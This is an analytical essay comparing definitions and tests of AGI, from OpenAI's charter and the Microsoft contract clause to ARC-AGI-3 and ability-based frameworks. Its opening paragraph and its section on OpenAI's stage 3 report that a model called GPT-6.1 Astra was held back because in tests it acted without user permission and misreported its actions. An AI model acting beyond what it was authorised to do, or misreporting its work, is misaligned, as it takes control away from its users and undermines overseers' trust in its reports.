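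A system can also work without supervision when it isn't fit to do so. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Infobae, it had sometimes gone ahead in tests without asking the user's permission, and had not always accurately reported what it had done. In one sense the model was too autonomous to release. OpenAI presumably meant a system that people could safely leave alone, but its charter doesn't say that.

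The phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans, so a system that reads contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers could pass or fail depending on the comparison group. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as doing the work "as well or better than a human", which would also include systems that only match humans.

It is also unclear whether cost counts in judging if a system outperforms a person. Suppose a paralegal finds 95% of the relevant emails, and a system finds 90% at a hundredth of the price. The client would probably prefer the system in a dispute over a garden fence, but probably not in a dispute over a house. An economist would say the system outperforms the paralegal only in the first case, although its work is identical in both.

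The charter also doesn't restrict AGI to mental work. Fortune's paraphrase adds "cognitive", but OpenAI's sentence covers bricklaying and nursing as well as bookkeeping. On a literal reading, software without a capable robot would have to meet the definition through office work alone.

OpenAI has also described AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", on an older web page titled *Our vision for the future of AGI*. That definition leaves out both work and autonomy, so a system that gave brilliant advice but could not act by itself would qualify.

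### Three ways to count "most"

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers all work the same hours. A new system outperforms the clerks and bookkeepers at everything they do, but does not outperform any other worker at anything.

| Occupation | Distinct tasks | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Does the system outperform them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerks | 30 | 30 | $40,000 | $1.2 million | Yes |
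| Bookkeepers | 25 | 10 | $50,000 | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Managers | 15 | 15 | $150,000 | $2.25 million | No |
| Care workers | 15 | 25 | $30,000 | $0.75 million | No |
| Builders | 15 | 20 | $50,000 | $1 million | No |

Whether the system outperforms people at "most" work depends on what the judge counts, and on whether care work and building are included.

| What the judge counts | Share of all work | Share without care workers and builders |
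| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 55% | 79% |
| Hours | 40% | 73% |
| Wages | 30% | 43% |

The system is an AGI by number of tasks, at least if it is autonomous enough. It isn't one by wages, even if physical work is left out. It qualifies by hours for office work but not for all work. If it also learned to outperform the 15 managers, it would qualify by all three measures with physical work included, because its share of wages would rise from 30% to 69%.

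Unlike a count of tasks, wages don't depend on how testers divide up the work, but they are only a rough guide to a task's value. A firm pays its lawyer the same salary for an hour of filing as for an hour in court. If filing took up much of the lawyer's time, a system that did all of it would seem, judged by wages, to provide a large share of the lawyer's value when it provided very little.

The charter also doesn't specify which year's jobs to use for the comparison. Most American workers in 1800 farmed, and machines now outperform people at most of what those farmers did. By the standard of 1800, machines met the "most" condition long ago, although no single autonomous system did. As machines took over farm work, people moved to other jobs. If an AI system takes over clerical work and the clerks move into care work, the share of paid human work that the system can do will fall even though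 the system hasn't got any worse. A definition that always uses the current mix of jobs might therefore never be met. Genewein and colleagues avoided a similar problem by fixing their human experts' technology at 2010 levels, and the charter would need a similar fixed date for its list of jobs.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI drew up five stages leading to the end point described in its charter. Its executives showed the stages to employees in July 2024, and Bloomberg then reported them.

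| Stage | Name | What the system can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | Come up with new ideas and help with invention |
| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of a whole organisation |

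These stages measure different things, rather than increasing amounts of one thing as Google DeepMind's levels do. "Reasoners" is about how well a system solves problems, "agents" about how long it works alone, and "organisations" about the scale of the work. A system could therefore reach the stages out of order. For example, one that made a useful discovery in chemistry but lost track of a two-day task would have reached stage 4 but not stage 3.

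As Bloomberg reported the stages, only the second includes a comparison with humans, and none has a threshold for deciding when a system has reached it. Stage 5, "the work of an organisation", could mean the work of a two-person translation agency or of Microsoft. Doing the agency's work might be easier than reaching Competent AGI, which requires median skill in most fields, while doing Microsoft's would be close to superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it.

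OpenAI told its staff in July 2024 that it was at stage 1 and close to stage 2. That September, after the release of its o1 model, Altman said the company had reached stage 2. In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived that year, and that systems able to find novel insights would probably follow in 2026. These correspond to stages 3 and 4, although he didn't number them. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, returned to the charter's term when he welcomed reporters to the era of AGI.

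The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra is relevant to stage 3 because a system can spend days taking actions for a user and still take some the user didn't authorise. The published description of that stage leaves unclear whether such a system qualifies, so OpenAI could claim to have reached stage 3 with a model it wouldn't release.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft put the term AGI in a contract, where a vague definition matters more than it does in a mission statement. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 in return for rights to its technology. Those rights could lapse once OpenAI reached AGI. Fortune explains that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

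The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, and the documents put that maximum at about $100 billion. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the passage and asks, in disbelief, whether that was now the meaning of AGI.

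The $100 billion threshold is a very odd definition of intelligence. A narrow system that designed a few best-selling medicines might meet it, while a system that could do every office job would fail if competitors offered the same thing for almost nothing. But it made sense as a contract term, because its purpose was to settle when Microsoft had received its share. Accountants could also check whether a system had generated the money, though judging beforehand whether it could do so would have required forecasting.

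On 28 October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement as OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft took a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion according to Fortune. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. In their announcement, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft did not name the panel's members or say what test the panel would apply.

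Both companies had money at stake in the panel's verdict. Until AGI, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud computing service, Azure, had exclusive rights to the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. OpenAI also paid Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. A verdict would have freed OpenAI from both obligations, so an early one would have suited OpenAI and a late one Microsoft. Glenn Lockwood writes in his notes on the deal that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also have ended with the verdict or in 2030, whichever came first.

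The agreement was more specific about computing power, which engineers can measure without defining intelligence. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI before any declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to computing-power thresholds.

The panel provision lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that replaced the conditions tied to AGI with dates.

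| Term | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who rules on AGI | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Nobody |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusive |
| OpenAI's sales through other clouds | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |

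The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) notes that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce AGI if it achieves it, and that the concept has lost nearly all its practical importance in its partnership with Microsoft.

The immediate reason the companies gave up seems to have been commercial, though the difficulty of defining AGI probably didn't help. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and that Microsoft feared a breach of the Azure contract. On 28 July, Malik's (2026) *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* reported that the companies had revised their terms "again". The change he describes, the end of Microsoft's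 exclusive access, is the one they made in April, so he may have been reporting the same amendment late.

Altman published a new set of principles for OpenAI at about the same time, in April. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they focus less on AGI than the company's charter did and more on who would hold power over the technology.

### Suleyman's million dollars

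Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and later joined Microsoft, thought that people should argue less about whether a machine was intelligent and more about what it could get done. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he proposed the term "artificial capable intelligence" for a stage between the AI of the time and AGI. A system at that stage can achieve complex goals in the real world with minimal oversight.

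Suleyman's test, which he called a modern Turing test, is to give an AI system $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The system would have to research what sells, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate the contracts and run the advertising. A person could approve some of the steps, open the bank account and sign the papers, as long as the AI did the work.

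The test's main strength is that its task is long and realistic, and nobody can write an answer key for it. A system has to recover when a supplier sends the wrong goods, for example, and a test of short, complete questions can't measure that ability. Morris and colleagues liked this emphasis on complex tasks that people value. They objected that the test is narrower than OpenAI's definition, and that asking a system to pursue only profit could encourage harmful behaviour. A system could pass quickly by selling counterfeit handbags, for example.

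A system could also pass by luck. Suppose a mediocre system has a 1% chance of making the million with a lucky product. If its developer runs 200 copies, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will succeed. A single success therefore means little unless the developer reports how many attempts it took. The copies would also compete with one another and with other sellers using similar software, so a system might pass in the month of its release and fail a year later.

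It is also unclear what failing this test would mean. Very few people, even among excellent paralegals, could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. A system might do most of an office's keyboard work and still fail. It could even be a minimal AGI by Legg's standard, since people can't typically make that much money so quickly.

### Whether value requires deployment

Morris and colleagues object to economic definitions mainly because a system's economic value depends on how it is deployed as well as on what it can do. These definitions also leave out abilities that people associate with intelligence but rarely pay for directly, such as emotional understanding.

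Suppose the paralegal's firm spends $100,000 a year on wages for marking emails, and a system could do the work equally well for a $2,000 subscription. The system's output is worth $100,000 if measured by the wages it could replace, but $2,000 if measured by its developer's revenue. With no change in the system's ability, that revenue would fall if a competitor offered the same service for $500, and it would be zero if the firm's clients did not allow the firm to upload their documents.

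The argument for economic definitions is that people care about AGI mainly because of its potential effects on output, wages and jobs. If a system passed every test but nobody would pay for its work, economists and office workers would have little reason to care about its score. Buyers also notice things that testers miss, such as whether the work arrives on time and whether someone will take responsibility for mistakes. If thousands of firms were free to use a cheap system for years and still preferred people, the system would most likely be worse at the job than its test scores implied.

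That is a good argument for paying attention to markets, but it doesn't justify a definition of AGI that requires market results. Firms can take years to change how they work, so low revenue is weak evidence against capability at first and becomes stronger evidence as the obstacles to use disappear.

The objection is strongest against the $100 billion threshold, which OpenAI could hardly have shown it had met without selling products or services. Suleyman's test needs only a small trial with real money. The charter's wording doesn't strictly require deployment, because "economically valuable" can be read as specifying which work to test, and researchers can then compare the system with people in controlled conditions. OpenAI took roughly this approach in GDPval, its 2025 test on work from 44 occupations. On that reading, wages determine how much each kind of work counts, which Morris and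 colleagues' grid doesn't specify, and a ban on using the system has no effect on its rating.

### "Super Intelligence" in American law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump had called for the change at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

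The order defines "Super Intelligence" by reference to the existing federal definition of AI, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That definition covers any machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. A program that recommends films or predicts tomorrow's demand for electricity is therefore a Super Intelligence under the order. Genewein and colleagues would reserve the term for something that outperforms tens of thousands of experts.

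The definition was meant to be temporary. Trump gave his science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflected the capabilities described in the order's opening section. That section describes current systems as amplifying human ingenuity and doing "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", but it contains no comparison group, list of tasks or level of performance to use in a definition.

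Even a finished proposal would not change the law, since only Congress can amend the statute. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that if Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, it could change which products fall under every law that relies on the current one. For instance, if a new definition replaced the current one and covered only systems better than human experts, those laws might no longer cover a program that scores loan applications.

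The firm also noted that the order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal. On the day of the deadline, Trump posted an attack on a Fox News presenter for saying "artificial intelligence", according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. He added that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make his term, "super intelligence", mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably need a cost-benefit analysis and could face a challenge on free speech grounds.

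Eight days after the deadline, Giella's (2026) *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* still gave the interim definition as the order's meaning of the term. She found that most officials had complied, but unevenly. A State Department web page called an initiative its flagship effort on Super Intelligence but used "AI" four times further down. If the adviser submitted a proposal, it had no visible effect on how agencies used either term.

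Within a day, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government used. Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged* prints the text, which includes a complaint that a new name can't hide a failure to deal with the technology's risks. Newsom's order concerns only what agencies call the technology, so companies in California have the same obligations as before.

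Some members of Congress want the term to mark a real threshold. Giella quotes a post in which Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, says Congress would reserve "SI" for language models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban such systems. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

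The first half of that definition is closer to what most researchers call AGI, and it may set an even lower bar. A system need only match humans, whereas OpenAI's charter requires it to outperform them, and "a broad range" could mean fewer than most tasks. The hypothetical system from the previous section, which equals or beats the median skilled person at eight tasks out of ten but can't find an object in a cluttered photograph, might well be illegal under the proposal. The summary doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with, which matters to developers because the proposed penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

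## Tests of general mental ability

Definitions based on wages, contracts or statutes depend on things outside the AI system. Some researchers have tried a more direct approach: they list the mental abilities people have and test AI systems for each one, as psychologists do with people. This makes it much clearer what a system has to be able to do, though it's less clear what a good score means for office work.

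### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory from more than a century of test results, grouping abilities together when the same people tended to do well on the tests for them. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list of digits, at the bottom.

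Hendrycks and colleagues picked ten broad abilities and gave each one 10% of the total. A system that scores 100% is an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory (holding information in mind while using it) | 2% | 4% |
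| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories quickly and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, gaining 13 of them in reasoning and mathematics and 10 in seeing and hearing. GPT-5 gained nothing on retrieval because both models made up facts too often to earn any of the four points for accuracy.

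Each ability consists of smaller tests worth a few points. One of them uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker has to work out the rule behind a set of patterns. A system can earn two points for puzzles in pictures and two for the same puzzles described in words. For each version, it gets no points below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th to just under the 90th, and two from the 90th up. GPT-5 earned two of the four points. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the best models did better than most people on the puzzles in words but worse than most on the puzzles in pictures. Khoja also co-wrote the definition.

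Steps like these make the total a rough measure. A system that improves from the 51st percentile to the 89th gains no points, while one that improves from the 49th to the 50th gains one. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. They expect ordinary engineering to be enough for most of the missing points, but think that storing memories needs a breakthrough.

A score of 100% is also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything the test covers, which is more than a college degree implies.

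Hendrycks and colleagues designed the framework so that anyone could grade a new model by hand, but in August 2026 their website for it still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still used their 2025 table for its frontier model's scores. The 57% therefore describes a model more than a year old. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so the framework could not measure any later progress in the subject.

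### The zero for long-term memory

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, the ability to learn something new and remember it later. Testers have to present the information in one session and ask about it in a new one, with internet search and other external tools switched off. In most of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, the system goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences between the two sessions, and in some, a week's worth.

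Some of the examples are close to office work. A tester might teach the system a procedure for cleaning a type of dataset, then give it a similar dataset to clean a week later. Or a user might say once how she likes to sign off her emails, and a week later the tester would check whether the system still signs off that way without a reminder.

GPT-5 fails because it stopped learning when its training ended. During a conversation, a model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. When the user starts a new session, that text is gone and the model is unchanged.

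Engineers can work around a model's lack of long-term memory by loading a long history into the context window, or by letting the system search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long histories take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to work that builds up over weeks. They also argue that search retrieves facts but doesn't replace learning from experience.

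Burnell and colleagues want to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, and to test it with its built-in tools. A chatbot that saves notes about its user might do quite well under their approach and still score zero under Hendrycks and colleagues' approach, if the graders treated the notes as an external tool.

The ten abilities have equal weight, so a system with no long-term memory would score 90% if it were perfect at the other nine. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that such a system would have a form of "amnesia". It would not be an AGI by their definition, but a reader who saw only the score might think it was nearly one.

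The total is sensitive to the choice of weights. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the forgetful system would score 70% and GPT-5 about 44%. If the total were the lowest of the ten scores, both would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues average the scores, even though their comparison of a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part is an argument for using the lowest one. They do recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

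### Profiles in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The researchers would also measure speed, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They don't propose a total score.

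They think earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. In their procedure, testers give a system and a large sample of secondary-educated adults the same tasks under the same conditions. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should audit the tasks and results. Testers should use several task formats for each faculty, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

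The result is a percentile for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is below the median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real situations, and one that is above the median on all ten to do well in many.

Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. People's abilities tend to go together, though, and if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would be one in 11. So even the "median" profile is more well-rounded than most people, but it is still far below Competent AGI, which is defined by comparison with skilled people.

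The March 2026 paper profiles only hypothetical systems, because Burnell and colleagues didn't think existing tests were good enough to profile real ones. They found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests for other faculties were public. They were working with academics on private replacements.

Some of the gaps remained in September, when *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the research organisation AGI Society, compared the published results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence but no direct evaluation of Astra on others.

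### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its first two benchmarks consisted of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

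The ARC Prize Foundation came to suspect that the leading models had, deliberately or not, trained on huge numbers of puzzles like its own. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example. Models receive the puzzles as numbers that stand for colours, and Google's Gemini 3 correctly worked out which number stood for which colour, although nobody had told it the code or the name of the benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan its moves. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge from books shouldn't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction. To make sure that luck wasn't enough, the designers ran programs that pressed buttons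 at random for a million steps and required that they beat none of the levels after the first.

ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but that doesn't mean every person can. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one public game, six of ten testers finished all seven levels and one finished none.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* bases a system's score on how many actions it takes as well as which levels it completes. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among first-time human players who completed it, divides that by the system's number of actions, and squares the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the median player gets 25% for the level. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. ARC Prize then averages the scores across games.

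In an invented six-level game, this would work as follows.

| Level (and weight) | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total (21) | | | | 10.5 |

The system finishes five of the six levels, but its game score is 10.5 divided by 21, or 50%. It would have scored 71% if it had matched the human players on all five.

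ARC Prize first compared systems with the second-best human player and later with the median player, which made high scores easier to reach. It also began to give scores of up to 1.15 on levels that a system finishes in fewer actions than people need, so a high score on one level can partly make up for a low score on another.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system loses no points for thinking between moves, however long or expensive that thinking is.

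### Astra's two scores

The leading models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that, on unpublished games, Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that they still fit in the context window. Astra can then continue its earlier reasoning instead of having to rebuild it from notes.

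The foundation ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Effort made a big difference with the Standard harness, although Astra did better with none than with a little, and hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter. This suggests that Astra lost points on the Standard harness mainly because it lost track of its own reasoning, and that extra thinking only partly made up for this.

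Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with another company's model, because the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's Standard score would confuse differences between the models with differences in the software around them. The 99.9% is more relevant for estimating what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's own tools.

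It is harder to say which setup gives the fairer comparison with people. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to their conditions. The foundation nonetheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It also tested Astra in a third setup that let the model write and run its own code, but warned that those results weren't comparable with the human ones because the testers had no such tools.

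With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now says that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

Astra was less cost-efficient. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the set, according to *Schema* (2026) for the number of games. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

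### Whether the scores predict office work

Hendrycks and colleagues say their score isn't "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". They test abilities that educated people commonly have and leave out specialised know-how, such as how to prepare a witness statement for a particular court. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

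Burnell and colleagues see good theoretical reasons to expect a link between a system's abilities and its performance on tasks. A system that can't plan will probably struggle with long tasks, and one that misreads people will probably handle difficult conversations badly. But they say researchers still need to show this link empirically.

A test of mental ability helps predict how well a person will do on tasks it doesn't include, because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. A job applicant who does well on pattern puzzles will probably learn the firm's filing system faster than one who does badly. But an AI system might be superb at the puzzles and unable to retain the filing system. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it's an open question whether a test item adapted from human psychology measures the same property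 in a machine.

AI abilities are somewhat related to one another, though. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies which found that many systems' abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. A model that beats another on one test will therefore often beat it on the next. This helps an employer choose between models, but it doesn't show whether either can do the job.

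Astra's scores on the two kinds of test can be far apart. The AGI Society's comparison lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which are closer to office work. All three figures are OpenAI's. The percentages aren't on a common scale, since 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means matching the median player, while 41.4% on AutomationBench could be better or worse than a typical office worker's score. Still, it would be wrong to conclude from the 99.9% that Astra could complete nearly any office task.

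ARC-AGI-3 also differs from office work in ways that its designers acknowledge. Its games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike a property dispute. The designers aimed for games that a person could finish in about 20 minutes, so a perfect score shows that a system can learn something new quickly, which matters at work, but not that it will remember it a month later.

A low score on an ability test is probably more informative than a high one. For example, Khoja and Hiscott report that models do worse on schematics and screenshots than on ordinary photographs. An agent that operates office software by looking at the screen is therefore likely to have trouble, at least until an engineer connects it directly to the data.

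### What forgetting would cost an employee

If the paralegal woke up every morning with her education intact but no memory of anything since she joined the firm, she could still check citations or summarise emails. But she wouldn't know who her clients were, what the witness told her last week, or that the senior partner dislikes footnotes.

She could keep notes, but if she wrote ten pages a day and took two minutes to read each page, after 24 working days she would need her whole eight-hour day to read them.

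An AI system reads far faster, so the problem would be expense. At 500 words a page, those 24 days of notes come to 120,000 words. If the system started 20 sessions a day and read everything each time, it would read 2.4 million words a day before doing any work, and the total would keep growing.

Searching the notes and loading only the relevant ones would take less computation, but the system needs the right search terms. The paralegal remembers what the witness told her in the kitchen, so she notices that an email contradicts it. If the conversation isn't already loaded, nothing in the email would necessarily prompt the system to search for it. An engineer could make the system search for every name in every email, which would catch this contradiction if somebody had written the conversation down.

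Notes work best for facts and explicit rules. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that memory systems score 68% to 85% on LongMemEval, a benchmark of whether a chat assistant can recall facts from earlier sessions. But according to the same paper, a system at the top of that benchmark can be near the bottom on the paper's own test of whether a system has picked up how a particular person reasons. At the paralegal's firm, a system might know that the partner hates footnotes but be unable to guess what else he will object to in a draft.

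How much long-term memory matters depends on the work. A system without it could check the citations in a brief as well as any other, because that task doesn't depend on anything from earlier weeks. Running a property dispute for six months means remembering a great deal, much of which people don't think to write down.

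## The frameworks compared, and applied to current systems

A system that can check the citations in a brief but can't run a property dispute for six months counts as AGI under some definitions and not under others. Shane Legg and the physicist Anthony Aguirre even use the same label, "full AGI", for different thresholds.

### Two meanings of "full AGI"

Legg's full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements. Aguirre's is more demanding. He sorts general-purpose AI into levels in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*.

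| Level | What the system can do | His examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-competitive, or "weak" AGI | Tasks at an average human level, sometimes better | o1, Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive, or "partial" AGI | Most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy | Possibly o3 with extra tools, in mathematics, programming and some sciences |
| "Full" AGI | Roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or beyond, without help | None |
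| Superintelligence | More than all human experts together | None |

To describe full AGI, Aguirre asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of, combined into one person who works for less than the minimum wage. A system that could compose a fine symphony but kept accounts only as well as an ordinary bookkeeper might still be a full AGI in Legg's sense, but it would not be one in Aguirre's. Aguirre's full AGI falls in the stage between AGI and ASI that Genewein and colleagues left unnamed.

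Aguirre isn't entirely consistent either. He requires expert level in his table but top-expert level in his main text, which could be the difference between the 90th percentile and the 99th. He also writes that full AGI could do any job that people do mainly by computer or phone at least as well as the person who now holds it. That claim is much stronger than Legg's laptop rule, but it follows from how Aguirre defines the term and isn't a finding about any system.

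### The definitions side by side

The last column shows roughly where minimal AGI and full AGI (in Legg's sense) and ASI would fall in each scheme. The placements are approximate because the schemes compare AI with different groups of people.

| Framework | What it measures | Compared with | Breadth | Needs autonomy or deployment? | Who decides | Minimal AGI, full AGI, ASI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
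| Morris and colleagues' grid | Quality of non-physical work | Adults with the relevant skill | "Most" tasks | Neither; autonomy has its own scale | Nobody yet, for lack of a benchmark | Competent; perhaps Exceptional; Level 5 |
| Legg's ladder | Whether a system has gaps | People in general | Every typical mental task | Neither | Teams that search for failures | His own terms |
| Genewein and colleagues | Results on tasks people care about | The median person for AGI, tens of thousands of experts for ASI | Most tasks for AGI, virtually all for ASI | Neither | Nobody can run the ASI contest | AGI; no name; ASI |
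| Aguirre's levels | Intellectual tasks | Average people, then experts | Roughly all, for full AGI | Autonomy | He names nobody | Above "weak"; below his "full"; superintelligence |
| OpenAI's charter | Valuable work | "Humans" | "Most" such work | Autonomy | OpenAI | One bar, above minimal AGI |
| OpenAI's five stages | Talk, reasoning, action, invention, running an organisation | People with doctorates, at stage 2 only | Varies | Autonomy, from stage 3 | OpenAI | No clear match |
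| Suleyman's test | Profit | Nobody | One retail business | Both | Whoever checks the accounts | Below AGI, in his view |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Well-educated adults | All ten | Neither | Anyone who gives the tests | 100% is above minimal AGI; no higher levels |
| ARC Prize | How efficiently a system learns | People from the general public | Any skill a human can learn, though its test covers only games | Neither | ARC Prize | Closest to full AGI; no level for ASI |

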